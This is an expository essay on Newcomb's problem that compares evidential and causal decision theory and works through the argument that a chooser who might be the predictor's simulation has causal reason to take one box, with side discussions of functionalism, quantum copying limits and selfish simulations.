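# Possibly being simulated: whether it should change a decision, and when it changes the decision problem

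## Newcomb's problem and the two theories that disagree about it

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. A person chooses between taking one box and taking two, after a predictor has forecast her choice and used the forecast to decide whether to put money in one of the boxes. Philosophers have argued about the right choice since 1969, often without asking how the predictor works. It could run a detailed simulation of the person, show the simulated person the same two boxes, and see what she takes. Suppose you are standing in front of the boxes and it occurs to you that the predictor may have done this. The simulated person would have your memories and reason as you do, down to the thought you are having now. If you can't tell from your experience which of the two you are, should that affect what you take?

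### The boxes and the order of events

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in his 1969 paper "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". In the usual version today, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor put the million in the opaque box only if she predicted that you would take that box alone.

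| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

(Nozick made both boxes opaque and simply told the chooser what the first one held. Schmidtz and Wright, in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, note that a transparent box leaves the structure as it was.)

The dispute depends on the order of events, which *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) sets out carefully. The predictor first examines you. After you leave the examination room, she makes her prediction and fills the boxes, and nobody can change their contents after that. You then go into a second room to decide, with pencil and paper and plenty of time. You may already have an opinion about the problem, but you are free to drop it. The time to think has to come after the boxes are filled, because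 anything you thought before the examination could have influenced the prediction. Neal also rules out a predictor who sees the future directly, and he assumes that you care only about the money you get from this one game.

R is the probability that the predictor is right, which we assume is the same for people who one-box and people who two-box. Nozick described the predictor as almost certain to be correct. Later writers often use 90%.

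R must also be the right figure for you in particular, given everything you know about yourself, and even a little knowledge of the predictor's method can break this condition. Neal takes an example from a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger about a game show with an oracle named Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time. One contestant is a graduate student in philosophy, and Cassandra asked her only whether she was one. The contestant can tell from her jeering classmates that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Neal concludes that she does not face a proper Newcomb problem, although the boxes and payoffs are standard.

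### Two calculations

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. To apply it, you imagine learning that you have performed the act, and you weight each payoff by how probable it would then be. If you learn that you one-boxed, the probability that the million is there is R. If you learn that you two-boxed, it is 1 − R. Neal's calculation runs:

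Value of one-boxing = R × 1,000,000

Value of two-boxing = (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000 = 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when R × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000, which simplifies to R > 0.5005. With a 90% predictor, one-boxing yields an expected $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. With a 51% predictor, the figures are $510,000 and $491,000. The predictor need only be slightly better than a coin because the larger prize is a thousand times the smaller one. If it were only ten times as large, R would have to exceed 0.55. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Neal doubts that, and anyone who follows EDT would have to one-box in that case, for an expected $600,000 rather than $401,000.

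Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act whose expected causal effects are best. Let p be your probability that the million is in the box. You are choosing after the predictor has filled it, so your act has no effect on the contents, and the same p belongs in both lines:

Value of one-boxing = p × 1,000,000

Value of two-boxing = p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

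Two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more whatever p is, and R does not appear in the calculation. The payoff table shows the same result, since the lower row has the higher payoff in each column. Decision theorists therefore say that two-boxing dominates one-boxing.

Dominance arguments depend on how one labels the columns, though. Schmidtz and Wright redraw the table with columns for "the predictor is correct" and "the predictor is mistaken". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 or nothing, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither option dominates. Defenders of CDT have a good answer. If the million is already in the box, taking both boxes makes the predictor mistaken. Whether she is correct therefore depends partly on your choice, so it can't be held fixed when comparing your options. Dominance reasoning is safe only when your choice has no influence on which column you are in.

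Nozick reported that people split almost evenly over the problem, and that each side tended to think the other was being silly. Professional philosophers still disagreed in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, where 39.0% favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one.

### What causes what

The standard explanation for the predictor's accuracy is that her prediction and your choice have a common cause. Your character and habits of thought at the time of the examination lead both to her prediction and to your later choice. In a causal graph, one arrow runs from your earlier state to your choice, and another runs from that state to the prediction, which in turn determines the contents of the opaque box. The contents and your choice together determine what you take home, but no arrow runs from your choice to the prediction or the contents. Your choice is evidence about what is in the box,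 because it reveals something about the state the predictor examined, but it can't change what is there.

Nozick supported the causal reading with a case that Schmidtz and Wright call Academic Disease. Joe's father was either Stu, who died of a hereditary disease, or Tom, who did not. The disease was genetically linked to a leaning towards academic life. Joe would like to be an academic, but he reasons that if he becomes an athlete instead, it is less likely that Stu was his father and so less likely that he will fall ill. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career for that reason, and most people will agree. But the parallel with Newcomb's boxes is looser than it seems, as Nozick conceded in a note. Joe's wish to be an academic should be as strong a sign of the disease as his becoming one, and he already knows about the wish, so his choice may give him no further evidence that he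 will fall ill.

The claim that choosing has no effect on the prediction comes from the description of the problem, not from CDT itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the general formula that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1981, which shows the difference. Lewis starts from what he calls dependency hypotheses, each a complete account of how the things you care about do and do not depend causally on what you do now. You work out the value of an act under each hypothesis, weight the results by your probabilities for the hypotheses, and add them up. Those probabilities stay the same whichever act you are evaluating. The standard Newcomb problem has two hypotheses to consider, that the million is there whatever you take and that it is missing whatever you take, and two-boxing is better under both.

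The same formula can recommend a different choice if the agent gives some probability to other hypotheses. Schmidtz and Wright consider a smoker who does not know whether smoking causes cancer or whether a gene causes both the cancer and the taste for cigarettes. Suppose that, to match the stakes of Newcomb's problem, avoiding cancer is worth a thousand times the pleasure of smoking, and that smoking is sure to be fatal if it is harmful at all. If she follows CDT, she should then abstain as soon as her probability that smoking is the cause rises above one in a thousand. Schmidtz and Wright suspect that many one-boxers are in a similar state of mind and have never quite believed that their choice has no effect on what is in the boxes. Whether or not they are right about one-boxers, a follower of CDT who seriously doubts that the choice has no effect has no guarantee that two-boxing is best,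 and the thought that you may be the simulation is one source of such doubt.

### The best advance plan

So far the question has been what to do once the boxes are full. One can also ask, before the problem begins, which policy it would be best to have. The ex ante optimal policy is the one with the highest expected payoff judged from that earlier point, counting everything that depends on the policy, including other people's predictions of it.

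Suppose you can decide the day before the examination how you will choose, and you will stick to that decision. Your policy is then part of the state that the predictor examines, so it affects her forecast. The expected payoff is R × $1,000,000 for a policy of one-boxing and $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000 for a policy of two-boxing. These figures match the EDT calculation, but here they measure the policy's effects, so CDT accepts them too. Both theories therefore recommend a policy of one-boxing for any R above 0.5005.

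Strictly, that holds only because Nozick excluded coin-tossing. His predictor leaves the opaque box empty if she foresees that you will randomise. Suppose instead that she reads your tendencies perfectly and puts the million in whenever you are more likely to one-box than to two-box. A plan to one-box with probability 0.51 would then secure the million and earn another $490 on average. Neal finds Nozick's restriction unmotivated, though it does keep the choice of plans down to two.

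For a follower of CDT, the best plan and the best act now differ. On the day before, she has every reason to make herself into a one-boxer. Once the boxes are filled, CDT also gives her a reason to take both, since doing so gets her an extra $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that CDT can accept both results, because cultivating a disposition to one-box may be rational even if the resulting act is not. One-boxers reply that they end up richer. Causal theorists answer that Newcomb's problem is an odd game that rewards irrationality. This answer is consistent, but it has rarely persuaded anyone who did not already accept CDT. Simulation uncertainty interests both camps because it might give a follower of CDT a reason to one-box at the moment of choice, which would bring her act into line with her plan.

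### Not knowing which chooser you are

That uncertainty concerns an unusual kind of fact. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, the philosopher John Perry (1979) describes a professor who wants to be on time for a department meeting and knows that it begins at noon. At noon he is sitting motionless in his office, and then he gets up and goes. He moves because he has come to believe that the meeting starts now, though he has learned nothing else about it.

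Such beliefs, called self-locating beliefs, are about who, where or when you are, rather than what the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) reports a metaphor that compares a person who lacks them to someone who has an accurate map but cannot tell where to put the "you are here" arrow.

In the ordinary Newcomb problem, you are uncertain about the world because you do not know whether the opaque box is full. If you are sure that the predictor works by simulation, you also know that there is a real chooser, who will receive the boxes, and a simulated one, which the predictor runs to find out what the real one will do. You could know all this, and even what each of them ends up taking, but still be uncertain which of them you are. This is called simulation uncertainty, and it bears directly on CDT because what your choice causes may depend on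 which chooser you are.

Whether a person who may be a simulation still faces Newcomb's problem is a separate question from what she should do. Neal holds that only a simulation of the chooser's thoughts could make predictions nearly perfect. Assuming that such a simulation would be conscious, he argues that the chooser could not tell whether she was the simulation, and that CDT would then recommend taking one box. He grants that a reader might think this scenario breaks the rules of Newcomb's problem. Such a reader can accept his advice to the uncertain chooser and still say that it does not settle the dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers, which was about a choice that has no influence on the prediction. Cassandra's contestant stopped facing Newcomb's problem when she learned how the oracle worked, although the payoffs had not changed. Learning that the predictor simulates people may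 or may not change the problem in the same way. If it does, the familiar complaint that CDT leaves its followers poor is as strong as it was in 1969, but if it does not, then what CDT recommends in Newcomb's problem depends on the predictor's method, and the complaint fails at least where the predictor is a simulator.

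## How being the simulation would give your choice a causal effect

A predictor who works by simulation has to finish before the real chooser starts to deliberate. In Neal's description, she measures your brain and body in great detail while you are in the examination room. She then simulates your coming deliberation on a computer, faster than you could live through it, and fills the boxes according to what the simulated chooser takes. You enter the second room after she has filled them. If the computer is slow, Neal adds, a strong gravitational field could slow time for you on the way there. Because the boxes are filled before the real chooser deliberates, only the simulated chooser's decision can affect whether the million goes into the real box.

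Several people noticed independently that you might be that simulated chooser. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal 2006) sets out the argument in about a page. Neal mentions in a note that he had written a paper on the idea twenty years earlier, which the journal *Mind* rejected. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson presented the idea in a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, as a solution he had not seen elsewhere. He wanted to take the million and still believe that the future doesn't affect the past.

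Put together from their versions, the argument runs as follows:

1. The predictor forecasts your choice by simulating you in front of the boxes.
2. The simulated chooser's thoughts and experiences are like yours, so you can't tell whether you are the simulated chooser or the real one.
3. If you are the simulated chooser, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in the real opaque box, and taking both causes her to leave it empty.
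4. If you are the real chooser, taking one box costs you $1,000 and has no effect on what is in the opaque box.
5. Whichever you are, you want the real chooser to end up with as much money as possible.
6. So if you think it likely enough that you are the simulated chooser, the act with the best expected causal effects is taking one box.

If we assume for now that the simulated chooser has experiences like yours and cares about the real chooser's money, the remaining parts of the argument are the claim about the predictor's method and the causal reasoning.

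### Why the predictor would need a simulation

Neal and Aaronson claim that a predictor who is almost never wrong must simulate the people it predicts, so the simulation doesn't have to be stipulated. Neal's reason is that small things can tip a decision, such as a memory that happens to surface or a pencil lead that breaks in the middle of a calculation. To be right 99.99% of the time, the predictor would have to reproduce your thoughts and the room around you in enough detail to include such things.

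Aaronson imagines a chooser who is annoyed with the predictor and decides by counting the letters in a few words connected with a childhood summer camp. The total, 27, is odd, so he takes one box. You could tie your choice to any fact about yourself in this way. Aaronson concludes that anyone who can reliably predict the choice can predict everything else about you. He calls the task "you-complete", after the NP-complete problems of computer science. An efficient solution to any one of those problems would give efficient solutions to a large class of others.

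Readers of the blog objected that the predictor only needs to know which box you will take, and that people have limited powers of computation and can't really base a decision on just any fact. A student raised a similar point when Aaronson presented the argument to a class on free will in *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, and he agreed that limited data would often be enough to predict a choice. He had once written a crude program to guess which of two keys a person would press next, and it was right at least 70% of the time for almost everyone who tried it.

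The objection is sound for moderately accurate predictors. Most people don't count letters, and a predictor who only sorted people into categories might easily exceed the 50.05% accuracy at which EDT starts to recommend one-boxing. Neal describes such predictors in detail and thinks you should take both boxes when you face one. The letter-counter example shows that a predictor needs something like a model of the whole person to succeed with every chooser, however eccentric. How much of the traditional problem the simulation argument covers therefore depends on the predictor's accuracy. A chooser who already knows that the predictor uses simulation doesn't need the stronger claim.

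### The causal graph with two choosers

When the predictor uses a simulation, the path in the causal graph from your state at the examination to the prediction also passes through a choice:

- State at examination → simulated choice → prediction → contents of the opaque box → money received
- State at examination → real choice → boxes taken → money received

As before, no arrow runs from the real choice to the contents of the box. There is also none between the two choices, which tend to match only because they have a common origin. The argument therefore gives the real chooser no new power over the box. You can be certain of every arrow in the graph and still not know which of the two choices you are making now.

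The two-boxer's central premise is that the predictor has already filled the boxes. This is true for the real chooser but false for the simulated one, because the predictor fills the real boxes only after seeing what the simulation does. Both choosers have the same grounds for believing the premise, so someone who thinks she may be the simulated one can't treat it as settled, even though nothing she sees suggests that the real boxes are still empty.

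One of Aaronson's commenters thought this proved too much. He argued that nobody can commit to anything in a simulated world, because whoever runs it can wait for your choice and then decide what is in the boxes. It would be simpler, he thought, to one-box for that reason and leave copies out of the argument. Aaronson replied that even a simulated chooser is trying to maximise what the real one earns, and that the real boxes obey ordinary physics. So the simulated chooser causally affects a real box that the predictor has yet to fill, and the contents of the simulated box don't matter.

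### Why dominance fails

Neal puts the payoffs in a table with four columns, one for each combination of who you are and what the other chooser does. Each payoff is the amount the real chooser receives.

| | You are real, and the simulated chooser took one box | You are real, and the simulated chooser took both | You are simulated, and the real chooser will take one box | You are simulated, and the real chooser will take both |
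|---|---|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one box | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

The two columns in which you are real reproduce the standard Newcomb table, and two-boxing is better in both. In the two columns in which you are simulated, one-boxing is better by a million dollars. Neither act is better in every column, so neither dominates.

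In the standard problem, Lewis's formula for CDT weighs two dependency hypotheses. The possibility that you are being simulated adds a third, that the million will be there if and only if you take one box. If you give that hypothesis enough weight, CDT recommends one-boxing.

Nozick also made the case for taking both boxes by imagining a friend who can see into them. Whatever the friend sees, he would want you to take both, and since you know this, you might as well do it. Neal replied in 2006 that the friend may not be there, because you may be a simulation that the predictor ran without him, and that a friend who is there and understands the situation will advise you to take one box.

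The second half of that answer is too quick. If the friend knows that the predictor never simulates friends, he can infer from his own existence that the room is real, and he should tell you to take both boxes. He would advise one-boxing only if he too might be part of a simulation. Nozick's argument fails in either case, though. If the friend knows the room is real, his advice is good for the real chooser, but you don't know that you are the real chooser.

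### How much one-boxing gains

Let s be your probability that you are the simulated chooser. The gain from one-boxing is the same whatever the other chooser does, so CDT needs only s to compare the two acts:

Gain from one-boxing = s × 1,000,000 − (1 − s) × 1,000 = 1,001,000 × s − 1,000

Neal assumes that you are equally likely to be either chooser, so s is one half and the gain is $499,500. How to set s is a hard question, but CDT favours one-boxing whenever s is above 1/1001, or just under 0.1%. At that value, s × 1,000,000 equals (1 − s) × 1,000 and the gain is zero. The expected gain from one-boxing is $9,010 if you think there is one chance in a hundred that you are the simulation, and $1 if you think there is one chance in a thousand.

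The threshold is low because one prize is much larger than the other. It equals the smaller prize divided by the sum of the two, so if the opaque box held only ten times as much as the transparent one, you would need a probability above 1/11. The threshold also depends on how reliably the predictor fills the box to match the simulated choice. Neal mentions a careless assistant who sometimes fills the box wrongly after a good simulation. If this happened one time in ten, the simulated choice would change the probability of the million by 80 percentage points instead of 100, and the threshold would rise to 1/801.

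The predictor's accuracy, R, does not appear in the CDT formula, but EDT does need it, because your own choice is evidence about the other chooser's. If you learn that you took one box, you should think with probability R that the other chooser did the same. Still assuming even odds of being either, the four columns of the table then have probabilities R/2, (1 − R)/2, R/2 and (1 − R)/2. If you learn that you took both, they have probabilities (1 − R)/2, R/2, (1 − R)/2 and R/2. The expected payoffs are:

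Value of one-boxing = R × 1,000,000 + (1 − R) × 500,500

Value of two-boxing = R × 1,000 + (1 − R) × 500,500

The difference is 999,000 × R. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the advantage of one-boxing under EDT is $989,010, nearly twice the advantage under CDT.

The two theories recommend the same act but assign it very different values. Neal attributes the difference to there being two choosers in this situation. CDT counts what one of them achieves by taking one box, which is $499,500 on average. If both take one box, the total benefit compared with both taking two is twice that, or $999,000, which is the figure EDT approaches as R nears one.

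You can also split the EDT figure into two parts. The first is the same $499,500 that CDT counts. The second is the value of the news about the other chooser. Learning that you took one box instead of two raises the probability that she takes one box from 1 − R to R. Her doing so is also worth $499,500 on average, so the news is worth (2R − 1) × $499,500, and the two parts add up to $999,000 × R. If R were exactly one half, your choice would be no evidence about hers, the second part would be zero, and the two theories would give the same figure. The first part is also why EDT recommends one-boxing here for any R above zero, whereas in the standard problem, where only the news about the prediction favours one-boxing, R has to exceed 0.5005.

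Averaging over who you are brings dominance back, this time in favour of one-boxing. Suppose the only columns are what the other chooser does, and each payoff is the average of the case where you are real and the case where you are simulated:

| | The other chooser takes one box | The other chooser takes both |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $500,500 |
| You take both | $500,500 | $1,000 |

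One-boxing is better by $499,500 in each column. Schmidtz and Wright's relabelled table was a poor guide because its columns depended partly on your choice, whereas these columns don't depend on it at all. You have no influence on the other chooser, even if you are simulated and she has yet to decide, because she can't see what you caused the predictor to put in the box.

Both theories recommend one-boxing when the predictor simulates you, so Neal accepts that the case can't directly test which theory is right. But he thinks it weakens the support for EDT. Many people find one-boxing most attractive when the predictor is almost infallible, and if she could be that accurate only by simulating them, CDT recommends one-boxing too. This argument defends CDT's verdict better than it explains why people favour one-boxing. Neal himself says the philosophical literature had overlooked the possibility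 of being the simulation, so few people can have favoured one-boxing for that reason.

### No influence on the past

Anyone who one-boxes to affect the contents of the box seems to need causes that work backwards in time. Nozick set that possibility aside, but some later writers took it up. Neal reports that McKay, in a 2004 paper, wondered whether someone facing a perfect predictor might reasonably conclude that she can affect what the predictor did earlier. McKay decided the idea raised too many new problems.

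The simulation argument doesn't require backward causation. The simulated chooser decides, then the predictor fills the boxes, then the real chooser decides, so every cause comes before its effect. The influence looks backward because the simulated chooser believes she is at a later point in this sequence than she really is. She seems to remember leaving the examination room and thinks the predictor has finished, but the real person she is a copy of is still being examined. If you one-box for the reason Neal and Aaronson give, you are allowing for the possibility that the predictor hasn't filled the boxes yet.

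### One choice or two

Other philosophers have defended one-boxing by holding that a single choice determines both the prediction and the act. The simulation argument is easy to confuse with theirs, but in it the simulated chooser influences only the prediction, and the real chooser influences only what they take.

According to Neal, for example, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn held in 2011 that you have in effect made your decision before the prediction, even if you have not yet considered the question, and that thinking about it later only reveals a view you already held. On this view, the decision comes before both the prediction and the act, and it can cause both in the ordinary way whether or not the predictor runs a simulation. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach quite a different conclusion. He holds that the choice is made in the second room, and that the real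 chooser makes it too late to affect the box.

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in a 2018 paper, treats a decision as choosing the output of your decision function. This is the procedure that takes you from your situation to an act, and it may also run in other places and at other times. If the predictor has an accurate model of you, the model uses the function too. So when a follower of FDT imagines one-boxing, she also imagines that the model one-boxes and that the box is full. Neal points out that the possibilities she compares can differ in the past, while a follower of CDT compares possibilities that differ only in the future.

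CDT and FDT differ in practice once you find out whether you are the real chooser or the simulated one. If you are certain you are real, you should take both boxes under CDT but still take one under FDT, because the predictor modelled the same decision function you are using. Neal considers a simulation good enough to be conscious but flawed enough for the simulated chooser to notice. In that case, the simulated chooser should take one box and the real chooser should take both, which would bring the real chooser $1,001,000 and ruin the predictor's record.

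Neal also claims that simulation makes FDT unnecessary, because CDT already recommends one-boxing where the predictor's model is most accurate. That is right only while the chooser is unsure whether she is real or simulated. Whenever the real chooser can tell that she is real, FDT and CDT give different advice. Neal allows that FDT might also have an advantage where a model is too accurate to count as prediction by category but not accurate enough to be conscious.

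Aaronson has given versions on both sides of this division. In the blog post he defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. A perfect simulation of you is then you, just as a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication, and he says that you lead a double life inside the predictor's head. This sounds like one person whose single decision has two effects. In the lecture he says that the simulation brings a copy of you into existence, and he makes the causal claim conditional: if you are the simulation, choosing both boxes will cause the predictor to withhold the million. Only this conditional version depends on simulation uncertainty. The benefit of one-boxing also differs between the two readings. If one decision controlled both the prediction and the act, one-boxing would gain the million and forgo the thousand, a benefit of $999,000. If you are one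 of two choosers, your act has only one of those effects, and at even odds the average benefit is $499,500.

Neal uses a calculation to argue against treating the real and simulated choosers as one person who must make the same choice. Suppose the predictor runs three simulations and goes by the majority, and that every chooser, real or simulated, takes one box with the same probability p, each using a separate random process. The real chooser's expected payoff is highest when p is about 0.99983. It is then $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than if everyone always took one box. The gain arises because a real chooser who occasionally takes both boxes will usually find that most of the simulated choosers took one.

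The result also holds when a CDT agent calculates from its own point of view. You have a one in four chance of being real, in which case one-boxing loses $1,000. You have a three in four chance of being simulated, in which case your choice matters only if the other two simulated choosers disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The expected gain from one-boxing equals the expected loss at the same value of p.

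This refutes the idea that the choosers must all take the same number of boxes. It is a weaker objection to the single-choice theories, because their defenders can say that the choosers share the probability p rather than the act it produces. Someone choosing one value of p for everybody would also pick 0.99983.

### Lewis's replica

The argument is simple, but it took surprisingly long to appear in print. In a 1979 paper arguing that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb problem, David Lewis called simulation the "potentially predictive process par excellence". He wrote that one could find out whether he would take his thousand by making a replica of him, putting it in a replica of his predicament, and seeing what it did. Neal quotes this passage and finds it strange that Lewis and others discussed simulation without noticing that a chooser might not know whether she was the simulated one.

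Lewis's paper is about the Prisoner's Dilemma, which may partly explain the omission. In the dilemma, two people each choose between cooperating and betraying the other, and Lewis treated each as a rough simulation of the other. Both prisoners are real, and each can know which one he is and care only about his own payoff. But the passage about the replica is closer to Neal's case, since the replica would have Lewis's memories and would think that the thousand in front of it was his to take. Lewis also suggested that an atom-for-atom copy of a person would be a good replica. Such a copy would have a working human brain, so whether a computer program can have experiences would not matter in its case.

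## What the simulated chooser must experience and care about

The argument for one-boxing works only if the simulated chooser has experiences like yours and wants the real chooser to get the money. If her experiences are not like yours, you can tell from your own that you are real. If she doesn't care whether the real chooser gets the money, you may still not know which chooser you are, but the chance that you are the simulated one gives you no reason to take one box.

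### Whether a simulation has experiences

Aaronson imagines a chooser who tries to prove that he is real by pinching himself. It doesn't help, because the simulated chooser does the same. But this reasoning holds only if the simulated chooser also feels the pinch. If the predictor's computer can, without producing any pain, calculate that he would flinch, then the pain does prove that he is real.

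Functionalism is the view that a state is a pain or a thought because of its causal role, meaning what causes it, how it interacts with other mental states, and what behaviour it leads to. On this view, a program whose states had the same causal roles as your brain's states would have your pains and thoughts, even without living tissue. Neal states that his 2026 argument assumes functionalism. In *Outside the Box*, an article from FQxI, a foundation that supports physics research, the physicist Hayden says it is widely believed that a good enough simulation of a brain would have experiences indistinguishable from yours.

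Many philosophers reject functionalism, and their best-known argument is John Searle's Chinese Room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows rules for shuffling symbols, and the symbols he passes out are good answers in Chinese. He understands none of it, so Searle concludes that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand Chinese either. In 2006 Neal defended the usual reply, that the person and the room together form a system that does understand. Searle's defenders answer that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. One of them, Stevan Harnad, mocked the idea that his head would then contain a second mind, and noted that the psychiatric literature on multiple personality records no such case. Neal replied that today's computers are at least a billion times faster than a person working through a program by hand. Nobody knows what the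 mind of a person that fast would be like, and we can't find out from psychiatric records of ordinary people. This is a good answer to Harnad, but it removes only one reason for rejecting functionalism.

The simulation argument doesn't require you to be sure that functionalism is true, even when the predictor uses a computer. If the predictor instead builds a flesh-and-blood copy of you, you need only believe that brains like yours have experiences like yours. For the computer case, let f be your probability that a program simulating you would have experiences like yours, and suppose that if it would, you think you are equally likely to be either chooser. On the simplest way of combining these, your probability of being the simulated chooser is f/2. CDT favours one-boxing when that exceeds 1/1001, so f has to be above about 0.2%. If f is 10%, you expect to get $49,050 more by taking one box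 than by taking both.

Some people are confident that a simulation of you would be what philosophers call a zombie, something that behaves like a conscious person but has no experiences. If they're right, you would know that you aren't the simulation, because you know that you aren't a zombie. Neal considers this view in a note, and thinks you should then treat the prediction like one based on statistical categories and take both boxes. He doesn't argue for this, but the reason is that your choice could affect the prediction only if you were the simulated chooser, and you have ruled that out.

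Still, the zombie goes through the same steps as the real chooser. The program generates the sentence "I am conscious, so I am real", the simulated body takes both boxes, and the predictor leaves the real box empty. The real chooser then makes the same inference, this time correctly, and gets only $1,000. Defenders of CDT will see nothing new in this result, since accurate predictors always leave two-boxers with less money. Others may doubt that anyone is entitled to such confidence when a zombie would express it in the same words. The reply must be that the real chooser's evidence is the experience itself, which the zombie lacks.

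The simulated chooser might not need to be conscious. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) suggest that whether you identify with something should perhaps depend only on how it behaves or functions. If you believe that something will act exactly as you do, you might treat it as an exact copy of yourself, whatever happens inside it. Aaronson comes close to this view in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), where he says that no operational test could distinguish a perfect predictor of your actions from a second copy of you.

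The argument originally relied on your not knowing whether you are the simulated chooser, which holds if the simulation is conscious. If you are sure it is unconscious, you know you aren't the simulated chooser, and you would be giving a positive probability to being one because doing so leads to better decisions, even though you believe it is false. Cooper and colleagues qualify this suggestion with a "perhaps", and it needs a justification that the conscious case doesn't.

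### How closely a predictor could copy a person

Even if functionalism is true, Neal doubts that anyone could simulate a human closely enough to predict every choice. Our world is quantum, and according to the no-cloning theorem, nobody can duplicate an unknown quantum state without disturbing the original. In a classical world, a predictor could in principle measure every molecule in your body as precisely as she liked, without disturbing you, and calculate what you would do. In our world, she would also need the room where you deliberate to be sealed off from the outside.

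Aaronson told a reader of his blog that, even if chance events in the brain affect your choice, a predictor would only need to know the probability p that you will take one box. If she filled the opaque box with the same probability, your expected payoff would be 1,000,000 × p + 1,000 × (1 − p), which is highest when you are certain to take one box. The main difficulty is finding out your brain's exact state in order to calculate p, which the no-cloning theorem may prevent.

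This matters only if thinking depends on such fine details. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson argues that the brain's large-scale workings are almost certainly classical. The complicated quantum states that a quantum computer relies on last a few seconds at most in laboratories close to absolute zero, and the brain is hot and wet. But he allows that the brain might amplify microscopic events, so that minds, unlike ordinary programs, can't be copied perfectly. He would welcome this, because perfect copies raise awkward questions about who you are and what you should expect to see, though he admits that such questions are no evidence about physics.

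Neal also considers the matter open. He guesses that a predictor could in principle create a conscious being quite like you, but that for some people this being would have a significant chance of choosing differently from them.

If Neal is right, his guess is a bigger problem for the predictor's accuracy than for the argument. A simulated chooser whose memory of a childhood holiday is slightly wrong can't know that it is. The error may lead her to choose differently from the real chooser, and she still can't tell which of the two she is. CDT's calculation uses your probability of being simulated, not the predictor's accuracy, so her mistakes don't change the gain from one-boxing. However, the nearly infallible predictor of the traditional story might be impossible for human choosers.

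### Two runs of one program

These physical limits don't apply to a chooser that is a program on a digital computer. Neal points out that a predictor could copy the program's entire state and run the copy on a faster machine. If both versions had the same artificial surroundings, with no video or other input from outside, the predictor would learn exactly what the original was going to do. Neal says this isn't the standard Newcomb problem, which is about how human beings should decide, and he isn't sure that the right choice for an artificial intelligence would be the same.

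Two identical runs may not make two conscious beings. If they do, Neal asks whether a single computer that carries out every operation twice, to catch hardware errors, also contains two minds. If they make only one, he asks whether there would be two after a barely perceptible change to some colours in one run's surroundings, which creates a tiny chance of different behaviour. He ends by asking whether the answer matters for anything.

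CDT recommends one box whether the two machines run two minds or one. If there are two minds, you are one of two choosers, as before, and one-boxing gains $499,500. If there is one mind, its single decision takes effect in both machines and one-boxing gains $999,000. With one mind, though, simulation uncertainty plays no part in the decision, because the mind is running on both machines and there is no question of which one it is on.

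### A simulation that cares only about itself

Suppose now that you might be the simulated chooser, and that you care only about what happens to you. The predictor will presumably end the simulation soon after you choose. If you are simulated, any money goes to someone else, and you face the same end whichever boxes you take. Neal accepts that you should then choose as if you were certain to be real, because that is the only case in which your choice affects you. CDT recommends two boxes, EDT recommends one if the predictor is reliable enough, and the old disagreement is back. (A selfish simulation does have some interest in putting off the decision, since she stops existing once she has made it, but that favours neither choice.)

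Supporters of the argument have mostly assumed that the simulated chooser shares the real chooser's goals. Aaronson said in his blog discussion that the shared goal holds "by assumption", and in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* he describes the two as having common interests. Cooper and colleagues use a single utility function over final outcomes, so every copy in their models wants the same thing by definition. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a post by a mathematics student on the forum LessWrong, is more cautious. The student isn't sure the assumption is reasonable and admits that the theory may fail at this point.

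If a perfect simulation of you is you, as Aaronson says in his blog post, then caring about the real chooser is just caring about yourself. Neal can't say this, because in the comments on the LessWrong post he recommends treating the real and simulated choosers as "two different people, making two decisions". He therefore has to explain why one of them should care how much money the other gets.

She wouldn't have to care very much. Let w be the value to you, if you are simulated, of a dollar for the real chooser, compared with the value of a dollar for yourself if you are real. A purely selfish chooser has a w of 0, and someone who cares equally in both cases has a w of 1. As before, s is your probability of being simulated. In the payoff table, taking one box gains $1,000,000 for the real chooser if you are simulated and loses you $1,000 if you are real, so:

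Gain from one-boxing = s × w × 1,000,000 − (1 − s) × 1,000

At even odds of being simulated, the gain from one-boxing is positive whenever w is above 0.001. As the simulated chooser, you only have to want the real one to get a million dollars more strongly than you would want an extra thousand for yourself if you were real. If w is 0.01, the gain is $4,500. The less likely you are to be simulated, the more you have to care about the real chooser. If s is one in a hundred, w has to exceed 0.099, and at the earlier threshold of 1/1001, nothing less than full concern is enough.

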